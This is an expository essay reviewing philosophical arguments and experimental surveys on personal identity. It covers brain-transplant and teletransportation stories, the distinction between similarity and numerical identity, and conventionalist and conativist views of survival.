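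Some of the answers could also reflect a belief that a person goes wherever the brain goes. In the transplant stories, the doctors move the patient's living brain to a new body whether or not the memories survive, so people with this belief should say yes in both versions. Latham and colleagues take the majorities as a sign that people are neither psychological nor bodily continuity theorists. The answers about the failed transplant support the first half of that claim but not the second, because the belief that a person goes with the brain is itself a bodily theory.

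### Three concepts of survival

Latham and colleagues argue that their results remove the evidence for a special bias in judgements about personal identity. If most people think they survive in every case, they are not contradicting themselves. They might think that continuity of either the memories or the body is enough, but that does not explain why most people also said they would survive when both were gone. Belief in what the philosopher Mark Johnston called a featureless soul, which could continue without the memories or the body, does explain it. This belief resembles the simple view that Ninan reached by thinking about the torture story from the inside.

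Their preferred suggestion is that people have three concepts.

- *Simple survival* requires very little, perhaps only that the featureless soul carries on.
- *Normative survival* is closer to Locke's view. It depends on the mind, and it matters for questions such as who deserves blame and whose future a person has reason to plan for.
- *Practical survival* depends on the body, and it is what people use to keep track of one another from day to day.

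On this proposal, most people say yes to everything because they take simple survival for granted, and fewer do so after a failure because fewer of their concepts apply. That fits the drop in the two conditions without injections. It also fits Tierney and colleagues' experiments, since punishment should go with the mind, and it explains why people still treat a woman with a severe brain injury as the owner of her car and her parents' daughter.

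But Latham and colleagues proposed the three concepts after seeing the answers, and none of their experiments was designed to separate them. Simple survival also requires so little that it's hard to say what answer would count against it. A useful test would give the same people one story and ask whether the patient is alive, whether the patient should repay an old debt, and whether the police would be right to close the missing-person file. If the answers differed as the proposal predicts, the case for three concepts would be much stronger.

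### Nozick's closest continuer

In the experiments so far, participants judged whether one patient was the original person. In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) instead presented 1,525 participants with two candidates, one with the original person's memories and the other with the body, and made them choose. They based their design on Nozick's closest-continuer theory (1981), from which De Freitas and Rips took their idea of competition. Applying the theory takes up to four steps.

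1. If nothing later continues the person at all, the person is gone.
2. If something does but nothing is close enough, the person is also gone. When a ship burns to ash and a shoal of fish happens to follow its planned route, the fish are not the ship.
3. If two candidates are close enough and neither is clearly closer, neither is the person, who has ceased to exist.
4. If one candidate is close enough and clearly closer than the others, that one is the person.

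This theory does not yet specify what makes a candidate close. If a ship's owner replaces every plank and someone builds a second ship from the discarded planks, each ship continues the original in one way, and someone has to decide how much the planks count. For people, Nozick let each individual decide how much each feature counts. He thought the weight a person gives to mind, body and other features partly determines who that person is, so two people could give different answers about the same case and both be right. A teletransporter might then kill one passenger and carry another safely to Mars, although it did the same thing to both.

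Nozick's theory also lets him give the reply that Williams thought fit only for lawyers. He can say that the man with A's body is A in case 5, because he is the best candidate available, but not in case 6, because the man with A's memories is a better one. Williams's objection still needs an answer, since nothing about the man in pain differs between the two cases.

### An accident in hyperspace

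Woike and colleagues asked participants to imagine travelling through hyperspace when the universe briefly overlaps with a parallel one. As a result, two people, A and B, will arrive at the destination, and the traveller will no longer exist in their present state. Each of five features goes to either A or B: the traveller's body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. The other person gets that feature from a stranger of the same age and gender. The researchers used all sixteen ways of dividing the features between two people, each with the labels A and B both ways round.

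In the first study, the travel company's insurance pays $100,000 in compensation, and the traveller must decide before arriving how to divide it. Woike and colleagues reasoned that selfish people would give the most to whoever they expected to be. They made the money compensation for the traveller's own accident rather than a windfall so that participants would be less inclined to share it out of fairness. In the second study, participants judged rival claims to an inheritance. They also said who the original person was afterwards, and how important each feature was for identity and for survival.

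Most participants based their decisions on memory, personality and psychology, and also considered the body and friends to some extent. This agrees with the answers to Nichols and Bruno's general question, and it is better evidence because a participant who wanted the person with the memories to have the money had to take it away from the person with the face.

How people divide money is still an imperfect measure of their beliefs about identity. A man might give money to the person who remembers his children because that person will look after them, even if he doesn't believe he will be that person. The measure is especially doubtful for possessions, because whoever loses the house needs the money. Many people also divide money evenly out of fairness. Woike and colleagues point out that this would make the differences between the features look smaller but could not create a preference for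 memory.

Many participants identified the original with both A and B, even though the two were very different people, one of them with the stranger's memories. Weaver and Turri had wondered whether a drastic psychological difference between the travellers would stop participants from calling them both Derek. The result is less surprising where the features were evenly shared, for example with the memories in A and the personality in B, because each then had a serious claim to be the original.

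### From transplants to the teletransporter

None of the transplant stories takes away the same things as teletransportation.

| Case | Mind | Living brain | Rest of the living body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, memories kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Transplant, memories lost | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Mind erased, then injections | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Teletransportation | Kept | Lost, with an exact replica | Lost, with an exact replica |

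Comparing the two transplants shows that the mind matters to some people even when the brain is preserved. The teletransporter preserves the mind too. But the comparison cannot show that the mind is enough on its own, because the patient keeps the original brain in both stories. Some people may think survival requires both, in which case they would say that the patient survives the transplant that keeps the memories but does not survive the teletransporter.

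It is even harder to infer what people who said they survived with no memories at all would think about teletransportation. If they were thinking of the brain, they should say that the scanner kills the traveller. If they believed in a featureless soul, their answer should depend on whether they think it would follow the signal. If they only meant that somebody was alive after the operation, they might say the same about the man on Mars, and we would learn very little about whether they think he is the traveller.

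Animalists have a similar reason to treat the cases differently. Brain transplants are the classic challenge to their view, as Madden (2024) explains in *Personal identity and the self*. Some defenders reply that the animal could survive as an extracted cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and in a sense regrow the rest when surgeons give it a new body. Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, finds this implausible because a cerebrum cannot regulate life processes by itself. Even if the reply works for transplants, it doesn't apply to teletransportation, because no part of the animal makes the trip.

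People seem to care less about whether the matter stays the same. Woike and colleagues mention an experiment, modelled on the Ship of Theseus, in which adults and children as young as seven heard about an organism whose parts were replaced one at a time and a second organism assembled from the old parts. Participants chose the one with the new parts as the original. This supports Hidalgo's claim about new atoms, but it also fits the animalist reply to him, since that organism stayed alive throughout.

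The hyperspace accident is closer to teletransportation than any transplant is, because the story does not mention a brain being moved. Participants who paid the person with their memories and personality did so without being told that this person had their old brain. However, participants could choose only between A and B, and someone who expected to die could still prefer one stranger to the other.

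Williams's own machine is closer still to teletransportation, because it transfers information and leaves the brains where they are. He needed the man with B's body to have real memories of A's life. To show that this was possible, he imagined doctors storing the information from a man's brain in a device while they repaired or even renewed the brain, then putting the information back. He thought it would be going too far to insist that the man could not have his old memories afterwards. The teletransporter also restores stored information, but to a new brain in a new body, whereas Williams's patient keeps the rest of his old body.

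## What do people mean when they say someone is or is not the same person?

Many experiments on brain transplants, beginning with Blok, Newman and Rips's story about Jim, measured survival by asking whether the patient was "still Jim". But people who say he is no longer Jim may not mean that Jim is dead. This affects how to interpret the best-known result from the question. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that people are less willing to call a patient "still Jim" if he has lost his conscience than if he has lost his memories. If this result is about survival, Locke and most of his successors focused on the wrong part of the mind, and a teletransporter that made travellers cruel would be more dangerous than one that wiped their memories.

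### Losing a conscience

In Strohminger and Nichols's first experiment, 148 Americans read that Jim has a car crash in 2049 and surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with frozen stock tissue. In one version he thinks and acts as before. In each of the others he has lost one thing, either the ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories of his own life, or his conscience. Participants rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

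The average was 2.3 for the unchanged patient and 2.7 for the one who couldn't recognise objects, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 3.7 for both the patient who lost memories and the one who lost desires, and 4.8 for the one who lost their conscience, the only average above the neutral point of 4. When participants explained their answers, 61 per cent of those who read about the lost conscience wrote that morality itself makes people who they are, while 34 per cent of those who read about the amnesia said this of memory.

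Strohminger and Nichols then asked 209 people to imagine pills that each remove one trait and leave everything else alone. Participants rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 per cent ("the same person as before") to 100 per cent ("completely different now"). Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality traits 52, and desires, memories and perception about 40 each. Erasing the memory of commuting to work scored only 22 per cent, less than curing short sight, which scored 32. Losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19 per cent, but losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69. Strohminger and Nichols infer that memory matters mainly because it connects us to other people.

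In two more experiments, participants judged which traits would follow a soul into a new body or survive reincarnation, and again judged moral traits the most likely to do so. In the reincarnation experiment, they chose each of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten non-moral ones, which included intelligence and humour. But Dranseika and colleagues point out that participants in both experiments had to assume that the same individual continues. The experiments can therefore show which traits people think belong most deeply to a person, but not which losses they think would end that person's existence.

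### The similarity objection

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that this research had confused similarity with identity. Dranseika made a related criticism in 2017. According to Starmans and Bloom, people who say that Jim is a different man since the accident mean that his character has changed, not that his debts are cancelled or that he needs a new passport.

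Parfit noticed that the ordinary remark "she is no longer the same person" uses both senses at once, because it means that one and the same woman has changed. *Withering Minds*, an article on dementia, compares two things a patient's child might say: "Lately, my father is no longer the same person" and "That is no longer my father." They sound nearly equivalent, but the ethical difference between them is large if we take the words literally.

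De Freitas and three colleagues (2018) replied that the simplest explanation of all the findings is the literal one. People believe that moral goodness defines a person, so "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." Simplicity does not settle the matter, because "eliminate the person" has the same two possible readings as "no longer the same person". It was more useful to find questions that allow only one reading.

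### Asking in other words

Some languages, such as Lithuanian, make this easier than English. Lithuanian uses *tas pats* for being one and the same thing and *toks pats* for being alike. When Berniūnas and Dranseika contrasted the two phrases for Lithuanian participants, more people agreed that someone who had lost their memories was the same person in the first sense. Dranseika later studied moral change with Nichols and Strohminger. Lithuanian speakers who judged a morally altered person to be dramatically different meant that the person had been transformed, and still regarded them as the same individual. This is unusually good evidence for the similarity objection because Nichols and Strohminger had made the original finding.

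Finlay and Starmans used simple examples with objects to show English speakers the two meanings of "same", then asked which meaning applied to a change in a person. In four experiments with 2,446 participants, they found that judgements of similarity best explained the earlier results. Most participants saw a change of numerical identity only when another person's brain or soul had completely replaced the original. Even then, a substantial minority said that the original person was still there, perhaps because the body was.

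This method has the advantage that it can produce both answers, but it does not show what those participants would think about the teletransporter. Someone who receives a stranger's whole brain also receives the stranger's mind, so losing either their own brain or their own mind could explain the answer. The traveller's replica has an entirely new brain but the traveller's own mind.

In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022) avoided the phrase "same person" by relying on how people ordinarily tell life stories. If we say that a general was flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard and later captured an enemy standard, we are talking about one man throughout. Researchers can therefore find out whether participants think a patient is numerically the same man after an operation by asking what happened to "him" before it, or how many people are in the story.

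They first applied this to a story by the philosopher Kevin Tobia. In it, an iron spike goes through the head of a railway worker called Phineas, and he changes from extremely kind to extremely cruel, or from cruel to kind. Tobia had tried to make the question clear by describing two men who disagree. Art thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, while Bart thinks Phineas died and somebody else now exists. Participants rated which man they agreed with on a scale from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart).

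Schwenkler and colleagues analysed answers from 268 people. As Tobia had found, participants' ratings were closer to Bart's view when Phineas became cruel (3.32) than when he became kind (2.65). But when participants were asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors, 92 per cent said one in the cruel version and 93 per cent said one in the kind version. So most participants did not take even Bart's talk of death literally.

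Their second experiment used Jim's transplant and had 171 participants in the final analysis. They reworded the story so that it didn't imply the patient had existed before the operation. For instance, they wrote that he "has no memories" rather than that he had lost them.

| Outcome of the transplant | "He is still Jim" (1 = strongly agree, 7 = strongly disagree) | "He was born in Chicago" (same scale) | Said the story describes one person |
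|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.93 | 1.23 | 86% |
| No memories | 2.73 | 1.22 | 91% |
| No conscience | 3.22 | 1.14 | 93% |

Of the three questions, only the one about whether the patient was still Jim got answers that depended on what had happened to his mind. This effect was weaker than in the original experiment. On average, participants judged that the patient was still Jim even when he had lost his conscience, and the difference between losing memories and losing a conscience was no longer statistically significant.

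These questions also have a weakness. Participants nearly always answered that there was one person, but Schwenkler and colleagues did not include a case in which most people ought to answer that there were two. Jim also keeps his body and most of his brain in every version. Dranseika and colleagues, criticizing names as a test, mention that people may say Uncle Ralph is in the urn on the mantelpiece without believing that a person is in there. Someone could add that "he" was born in Chicago, so the use of "he" does not guarantee that anyone has survived and may only show that speakers are following a body or its remains.

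### A third meaning

Similarity doesn't fully explain the moral results. Similarity is symmetrical, so a kind man who becomes cruel should differ from his former self as much as a cruel man who becomes kind. But people are more inclined to say that Phineas is gone when he changes for the worse.

Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, explains this by comparing "Phineas" with words such as "scientist". A physics professor who runs experiments but ignores all evidence against her theory is a scientist in one sense. People will also agree that she isn't one, given what it really means to be a scientist. Similarly, the cruel man is obviously Phineas in one sense, and a bank would still let him use his account, but he fails to live up to what it really meant to be Phineas.

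Knobe supports this with two findings. First, De Freitas and colleagues found the same asymmetry with things other than people. Participants were more inclined to say that a physics paper was no longer really that paper when a revision removed its good parts than when it removed its bad ones. The second finding concerns a woman called Robin, who signs a document refusing resuscitation and later develops dementia. Participants were no less willing to let the document govern her treatment when dementia had taken away her good traits than when it had taken away her bad ones. If they had thought that losing her good traits made her a different person, they should have been less willing to apply Robin's instructions to her.

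### Whom would you save?

Everett and colleagues hoped to answer Starmans and Bloom by asking about duties. We owe our mother things we don't owe strangers, and dyeing her hair doesn't change this, because she is still our mother. So if people who say a loved one is "not the same person" mean it literally, they should feel that they owe the patient less.

In *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020), 290 participants each chose someone close to them, such as a parent, friend or spouse. They then read that a mad scientist had kidnapped this person and swapped their brain with a stranger's. In different versions of the story, both patients were mentally unchanged, both had lost all their memories, or both had lost their consciences. Participants said which patient, if either, was their loved one. Then they learned that both patients were dying and that there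 was only enough medicine for one. A second experiment, with 288 participants, instead asked which patient they would take home and look after until death.

| What the patients lost | Neither is my loved one (experiment 1) | Would save neither | Neither is my loved one (experiment 2) | Would care for neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| All memories | 32% | 5% | 31% | 28% |
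| Conscience | 40% | 23% | 33% | 32% |

In the first experiment, people were less likely to recognise a loved one who had lost their conscience, and less likely to save them. Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier answers were partly about identity. They could not explain why the second experiment, which used almost the same instructions, did not reproduce the effect on identity.

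Even the results of the first experiment do not fit their argument well. Among participants whose loved one had lost all their memories, 63 per cent identified the patient with the loved one's brain as that person, but 86 per cent chose to save this patient. At least 23 per cent therefore saved someone they had not identified as their loved one. It is also hard to explain by a belief about identity why 23 per cent saved neither patient after the loss of conscience. Even if they thought both patients were strangers, they had a reason to give the medicine to one of them rather than waste it. These participants may have thought that someone who is unmoved by threats to torture their family is dangerous, or not worth saving.

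Everett and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fully separate identity from similarity. They suggest that the law sets time limits on prosecuting some crimes partly because the offender has changed. This may be true, but we can think that a man of seventy no longer deserves punishment for what he did at twenty without thinking that the young man has died.

### Who pays the fine?

Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, asked about debts and punishments, which depend less on affection. In their first study, 289 people read about someone who takes out a $10,000 loan, gets a speeding ticket on the way home, and later needs a partial brain transplant. Afterwards the patient has either forgotten how to swim or lost their conscience. Participants judged the patient without a conscience to be more of a different person. But, as Starmans and Bloom would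 predict, 87 per cent said that the patient still had to repay the loan and 92 per cent that the patient had to pay the ticket, whichever loss participants had read about.

The other studies were about complete brain swaps. Jane owes $2,000, and after a car crash surgeons swap her brain with Anne's. Participants decided how much the bank should take from each woman's account. Of the 257 who did not cancel the payment, 50 per cent took all of it from Jane's old account and 21 per cent took all of it from Anne's. Protzko and colleagues interpret the larger figure as the share who think that debts follow the body. But taking the money from Jane's old account does not show where a participant thinks Jane is, because someone who thinks she now lives in Anne's body may also think that she still owns the account and that her debt should come out of it.

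The next study avoids this problem by asking about prison. A court has sentenced John to 20 months for tax fraud, surgeons have swapped his brain with Adam's, and participants had to divide the months between "John's body with Adam's brain in it" and "Adam's body with John's brain in it". Protzko and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants, sampled to resemble the American adult population, and analysed the 77 per cent who understood that John's memories had gone with his brain. Forty-one per cent sent only the man with John's brain to prison, and 11 per cent only the man with John's body. Most of the others divided the sentence, although it is odd to think that two men can each be partly guilty of one man's crime. Participants disagreed more about who should sleep with John's wife, a question De Freitas and Rips also used. Twenty-six per cent chose only the man with John's brain, and 21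 per cent only the man with his body.

In another study of the same size, Protzko and colleagues looked for beliefs that might explain the disagreement. People were more likely to assign the fine to the body if they believed in hidden essences, for example that a violent criminal's heart could make its recipient more violent. So, to a lesser degree, were people who thought that the mind is distinct from the brain. They presumably believe that something of John stays behind when his brain leaves. When the fine was replaced by a benefit, the remaining days of a gym membership, people who believed in essences were again less likely to assign it to the mind.

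Protzko and colleagues compared 679 lay participants with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. The professionals were better educated and believed less in essences, which should have made them favour the mind. Instead, they were more likely than lay people to make the man with John's body pay the fine and fulfil his work contract. Protzko and colleagues suggest this is because professionals are used to enforceable rules, and a body is easier to identify than a mind.

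If that explanation is right, the professionals' answers are a poor guide to what they think about survival. A bank manager could believe that John is in Adam's body and still collect from the man whose face and fingerprints match the file. However, the professionals also differed from lay people when asked simply "Where is John?" Forty per cent of them said that he was in the room with his old body, compared with 32 per cent of lay people. Answers to this question correlated with answers about the fine at 0.45 and about the contract at 0.44. Beliefs about where John is and what he owes are therefore connected, but they share only about a fifth of their variation.

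### What each wording probes

| Question | What it mainly probes | What else could produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Is he still Jim?" or "Is he the same person?" | Resemblance, especially in moral character | A belief that Jim is dead, or that he no longer lives up to what he was |
| "How much has he changed?" | Resemblance | Very little |
| "Was he born in Chicago?" or "How many people are in the story?" | Survival | Following a body, whoever is in it |
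| "Where is John?" | Survival | Using "John" for whoever looks or acts like him |
| "Do you survive the procedure?" | Survival | Meaning only that a patient is alive afterwards |
| "Whom would you save?" | Obligation | Affection, or fear of the patient |
| "Who pays the fine or goes to prison?" | Obligation | What banks and courts could enforce |

If people have several concepts of survival, as Latham and colleagues propose, even the wordings that probe survival might not all agree.

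### Is the replica the same person?

Suppose a woman reads Parfit's story about the trip to Mars and somebody asks her whether the replica is the same person as the traveller. She says yes, because he tells the same jokes, loves the same wife and would keep the same promises. In the everyday sense, two close friends can be "practically the same person", and the replica is far more like the traveller than any friend could be. Then she learns that the question was about survival. She says that the traveller died on Earth and that the man on Mars is a different man, whom a machine made an hour ago. She may add that the man on Mars should bring up the traveller's children, since they need a father and he loves them. Her answers are consistent because the first is about similarity, the second is about survival, and the third is about who should care for the children.

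The opposite combination is just as consistent. If a fault in the machine took away the traveller's conscience, someone who believes that people survive teletransportation might say that the traveller arrived safely but was no longer the same person.

The ambiguity may therefore skew results in opposite directions for the two kinds of story. Jim keeps his body and most of his brain but loses a trait, so people who take "the same person" to mean resemblance are more likely to say no, and researchers may overestimate how many people think he is gone. The replica is stipulated to have all the traveller's traits, so people who take the question that way will say yes, and researchers may overestimate how many people think the traveller survives.

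Weaver and Turri's question about where Derek was partly avoids this problem, because participants who thought the man on Venus was only an excellent substitute could have answered "nowhere". Asking whether the man on Venus was born on Earth would be another check. In Jim's case, answers to this sort of question may only show that people are following his body, but in Derek's case no body travels to Venus. If someone says the man who steps out there was born on Earth, it's hard to see what they could mean except that he is Derek.

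## Can people's answers show whether the machine kills?

Philosophers are almost evenly divided over whether the teletransporter kills the traveller, and lay people's answers vary with the story they read. How much we can learn from these answers about whether the traveller survives depends on why people disagree. The disagreement has four main explanations, and different ones may be true of different people.

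| Why people disagree | What an answer is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Some people are wrong about a fact | Whether the traveller survives, if the person answering is reliable |
| They read the question differently | The answer to whatever question that person had in mind |
| They have different concepts of a person | How that person uses the word |
| There is no fact beyond their attitudes | What that person would survive, and perhaps nobody else |

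### If some people are wrong about a fact

If the traveller either lives or dies regardless of what anybody thinks, then many of the people who answered are wrong, and we need a way to tell which side is mistaken. One idea is to count votes. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority in a large group is very probably right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and voters make their mistakes independently.

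In 2020, 76 more philosophers chose death than survival. If each had a 52 per cent chance of being right, every extra vote for death would multiply the odds that teletransportation kills by 52/48, or about 1.083, and 76 extra votes would multiply them by more than 400. Someone who started out undecided should then be almost certain that it kills. But at the comparable departments, survival led by about eleven votes, and the same calculation gives odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favour of survival.

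The assumption of independence fails here because philosophers learn about the teletransporter from the same few authors, and one vivid story can lead hundreds of them into the same mistake. A five-point lead is therefore very weak evidence about whether the machine kills.

There is still an ordinary reason to listen to people who have studied a question. Philosophers know that "the same person" can mean only that someone is similar. They also know that their answer about one case commits them to answers about others, such as one in which a second replica appears on Io. A lay participant new to the story has a minute or two to think of all this.

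However, studying the question does not seem to bring agreement. Specialists do not seem to answer differently from other philosophers, and the comparable departments were closer to an even split in 2020 than in 2009. A majority answer would be a guide to the truth if philosophers tended to converge on it, but they have not converged on this question, and Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that their results are such a guide.

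### Is the case too strange to judge?

Some philosophers think nobody's verdict on such a case is worth much. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* attributes to Kathleen Wilkes and Lukas Meier the worry that these stories are so far removed from the actual world that applying our concepts to them is like throwing darts in the dark. We learned to use the word "survive" in a world where a person's mind and living body end together, and that may not have taught us how to use it when one ends without the other. Edouard Machery is sceptical about philosophical thought experiments in general, partly because people's verdicts vary with things irrelevant to the truth, such as how a researcher presents the case.

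A case can be strange and still easy to judge. Nobody has been to Mars, yet everybody agrees that Parfit's narrator would survive the journey by spaceship. The New Scanner is as fanciful as the ordinary teletransporter, and most participants who read a story like it identified with the living original. The sceptics have a stronger argument if they say that our judgement is weakest where mind and body separate, since philosophers need it for those cases.

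Variation between stories is also not always a sign of error. Latham and colleagues call a feature of a story relevant if there is some plausible account of why it might matter to survival. People are more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent death rate. The facts are the same, so that difference is irrelevant. The choice between "kill" and "disassemble" is also irrelevant if the words describe the same event. But whether the copy remembers having just been in the other body is relevant on any psychological view, so some of the variation in answers about teletransportation is reasonable by this standard.

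Latham and colleagues looked for contradictions in people's answers to Williams's two stories and found none, which removes one reason to suspect bias. They set aside general worries about thought experiments. They mention that disagreement about teletransportation might show that these stories are a poor way to gather judgements, or that there are no facts about identity for the judgements to match.

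### Do lay answers rest on a mistaken picture of nature?

Another way to discount lay answers is to show that they come from a bad source. Rose, in *Persistence Through Function Preservation*, makes this argument about judgements of whether an object still exists after a change. In one story, John builds a rowboat called Drifter, replaces all its planks over thirty years, and then builds a second boat from the old planks. Participants rated which boat was Drifter, from 1 (the boat with new planks) to 7 (the boat made of old planks). Others read similar stories about an organism or a rock that John takes apart and rebuilds in the same way. In some versions, one of the two final objects still did what the original had done, which for the organism and the rock was to relieve John's eczema.

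| Object | The one with new parts still works | No function mentioned | The one made of old parts still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowboat | 2.79 | 3.75 | 5.03 |
| Organism | 2.94 | 3.72 | 4.81 |
| Rock | 3.27 | 4.16 | 5.75 |

The 320 participants favoured whichever object still worked, about as much for rocks as for boats. In another experiment, participants were no less likely to say a rock had survived when someone had smashed it into tiny pieces than when he had merely dented it. Their answers depended on whether the rock kept its function.

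Rose attributes this to people's habit of seeing purposes everywhere, as though some agent had designed the natural world. In another experiment, participants who agreed more strongly that "Nature is driven to preserve things" were more likely to say that a broken rock had survived. Rose compares such judgements to the testimony of a witness who turns out to hold a lunatic theory of the subject. The testimony might be true, but it no longer gives us a reason to believe it. He concludes that philosophers should ignore lay people's judgements about the persistence of objects.

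This argument would discredit philosophers too if they had the same habit. To show that they don't, Rose cites an experiment by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen and colleagues, who asked people to judge statements such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". Given time to think, college students accepted 45 per cent of these false explanations, other lay people 40 per cent, academics in the humanities 21 per cent and physical scientists 15 per cent. The humanities academics knew no more science than the students, so Rose suggests that years of analytical training made the difference. But the humanities academics came from English, classics and history departments, and the experiment tested no philosophers. When they had to answer quickly, the academics accepted more of the false explanations, 32 per cent in the humanities and 29 per cent in the sciences.

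The argument is hard to extend to the teletransporter, because Rose did not ask about people and it is unclear what a person's function would be. But it may suggest why most of Weaver and Turri's participants thought that Derek had reached Venus. Derek sets out to visit his wife, and the man who steps out does so. The copy in De Freitas and Rips's laboratory has no task to complete, and nobody has tested whether giving it one would change the answers. Rose, Schaffer and Tobia did set purpose against value in four studies, though, reported in *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments*. They found that purpose directly drove judgements of persistence, while value did not.

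People may also have a sensible reason to consider function. If the original rock soothed John's eczema and only one of the two candidates does, that is some evidence that this candidate is the original. This reasoning does not require believing in a purposeful Mother Nature, although Rose's last experiment suggests that such a belief plays some part.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that lay people's answers shouldn't count. Rose admits that experts disagree about persistence, and suggests that they might have to choose between theories on grounds such as simplicity and elegance. That is of limited help with the teletransporter, because the biological and psychological views are both fairly simple.

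### If people read the question differently

The survey question did not describe the machine, and "the same person" can mean survival or resemblance, so some of the people who disagreed must have been answering different questions, and they can both be right. Even "Will I survive?" has more than one meaning. In *Conventionalism about Persons and Reflexive Reference*, Longenecker imagines a woman called Priya who asks an attendant this question an hour before her trip because she is afraid that the machine will malfunction. The attendant reassures her that it almost never does. Half an hour later she asks again, but the safety record is no comfort because she now wants to know whether the person who steps out after a perfect trip would really be her.

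If most disagreement comes from misreadings, researchers should be able to reduce it by describing the case fully and asking a question with only one meaning. The new answers would be better evidence of whether the machine kills, and much of the existing data would be of little use. A clearer question worked for the story of Phineas, a railway worker whose character changes, when researchers asked how many people were in it.

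It is unlikely to work as well for the teletransporter. Hidalgo and the animalists can agree on every detail of the slow trip to Titan, including the percentage of new atoms, and on the fact that they are asking about numerical identity, but still disagree about who arrives.

### If people have different concepts

Perhaps people disagree because they mean different things by "person". Miller's *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* (2009) describes a view on which more than one thing sits in the cubicle. One lasts as long as the living body, and another lasts as long as the mind. The two have always been made of the same matter, so nobody has needed to say which of them "person" refers to. When the scanner starts, the first ends and the second continues to Mars.

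Two communities could know everything about the machine and still use the word "person" differently. The "somatophiles", who care about bodies, would use it for the first thing, and the "teletransporters" would use it for the second. A somatophile who says that she would not survive and a teletransporter who says that she would are then both right. Some defenders of this view add that our own usage has never settled on one candidate. If so, it is neither true nor false that the person survives, and we should expect people to hesitate and give conflicting answers.

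If this explanation is right, an answer is good evidence of how the speaker uses a word, but no evidence that anyone else is mistaken. Researchers could then use a survey to learn which concepts are common, but not who is right about the machine.

One difficulty is that the two communities no longer seem to disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one uses "bank" for a river bank and the other for a savings bank. Defenders reply that "person" plays the same role in both communities. Each uses it for whoever owns the house, deserves the blame and should dread tomorrow's operation, but a different thing fills that role in each.

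The view that the disagreement is only about words faces a more serious difficulty. If we gave the two things different names, everyone could agree that the body-person stops existing in the cubicle and the mind-person arrives on Mars, but Priya would still want to know which of the two she is.

### If there is no fact beyond people's attitudes

Conativists hold that Priya's own attitudes help to settle whether the machine kills. "Conation" is an old term for wanting, hoping and fearing, as opposed to believing. In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that tomorrow's pain will be mine partly because I am disposed to dread it. The more natural view is the reverse, that I dread the pain because it will be mine. On their definition, an earlier and a later stage of a life belong to the same person when some suitable relation, such as continuity of mind or of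 body, connects them, and someone at one of those stages wants that relation to hold or cares about it in a similar way.

They have two main reasons for this. First, a theory of survival should pick out something that people care about, and this theory could hardly fail to do so. Second, in some disputes about survival, neither side seems to be at fault. In their example, Martha and Phyllida agree that there are no souls, and they agree on how the machine works and what "survive" means in English. Martha thinks she can survive teletransportation, and Phyllida thinks that she herself cannot. Suppose the two women use the same machine, one after the other.

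1. The machine does exactly the same thing to each woman. It destroys her body and builds a replica on Mars with all her memories and traits.
2. Continuity of mind therefore connects each woman to her replica, and continuity of body does not.
3. Martha looks forward to the experiences of anyone who will have her mind. She feels this about nobody else, so continuity of mind is what counts for her.
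4. Phyllida looks forward only to what will happen to her living body, so bodily continuity is what counts for her.
5. The relation that counts for Martha reaches Mars, so she survives. The one that counts for Phyllida ends in the cubicle, so she dies, and the woman on Mars is somebody new.

If Martha survives teletransportation and Phyllida dies, no physical difference between their trips explains why. Nozick's theory also allows this, because it lets each person decide how much body and mind count toward survival. Martha's "I will survive" doesn't contradict Phyllida's "I will not", because each woman is talking about herself.

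Neither woman chose her attitudes. Conativists do not think people can change them at will, and many may be deeply rooted in human psychology. The attitudes may also change during the trip. Suppose the woman who steps out in Phyllida's place looks back on Phyllida's life with pride and regret, as people ordinarily look back on their own. By her standards she is Phyllida and survived the trip, but by the standards Phyllida had before the trip, she is not Phyllida. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that the same-person relation can hold in one direction and not in the other.

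If conativism is true, the question "survival or death?" has no single right answer, because it doesn't say who is travelling. A person's answer about herself has some authority, but even that may be a poor guide. *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* suggests that communities could have hidden dispositions that appear only when somebody uses the machine. People might find that they greet the arrivals as old friends and hold them to promises made before the trip, whatever they had told researchers beforehand.

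### When a husband and wife disagree

In *Assessor Relative Conativism*, Miller considers people who judge each other's survival, whereas Martha and Phyllida each spoke only about herself. Mary cares about continuity of mind, but her husband Jeremy cares about continuity of body, both his own and hers. He begs her not to enter the machine. Under the version of conativism in the last example, Mary's attitudes determine whether she survives, so Jeremy's warning is false and his fear is misplaced. Miller sees no good reason to privilege Mary's attitudes, since Jeremy also has a great deal to lose.

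Miller therefore proposes that a claim about survival is true or false only relative to the person assessing it, much as "Vegemite is tasty" may be true for one person and false for another. Freddie, a third person in the example, thinks that survival requires continuity of both mind and body.

| Who is assessing | What matters to them | "Mary survives teletransportation" | "Mary survives brain death" |
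|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mind | True | False |
| Jeremy | Body | False | True |
| Freddie | Both | False | False |

This explains why Jeremy keeps pleading after he understands Mary's point of view, and why the two seem to disagree about the same claim. It also helps with infants, who may have no settled attitudes about their own future. If a sick baby needs one of two treatments, and only one preserves psychological continuity, parents who care about that continuity have a reason to choose that one.

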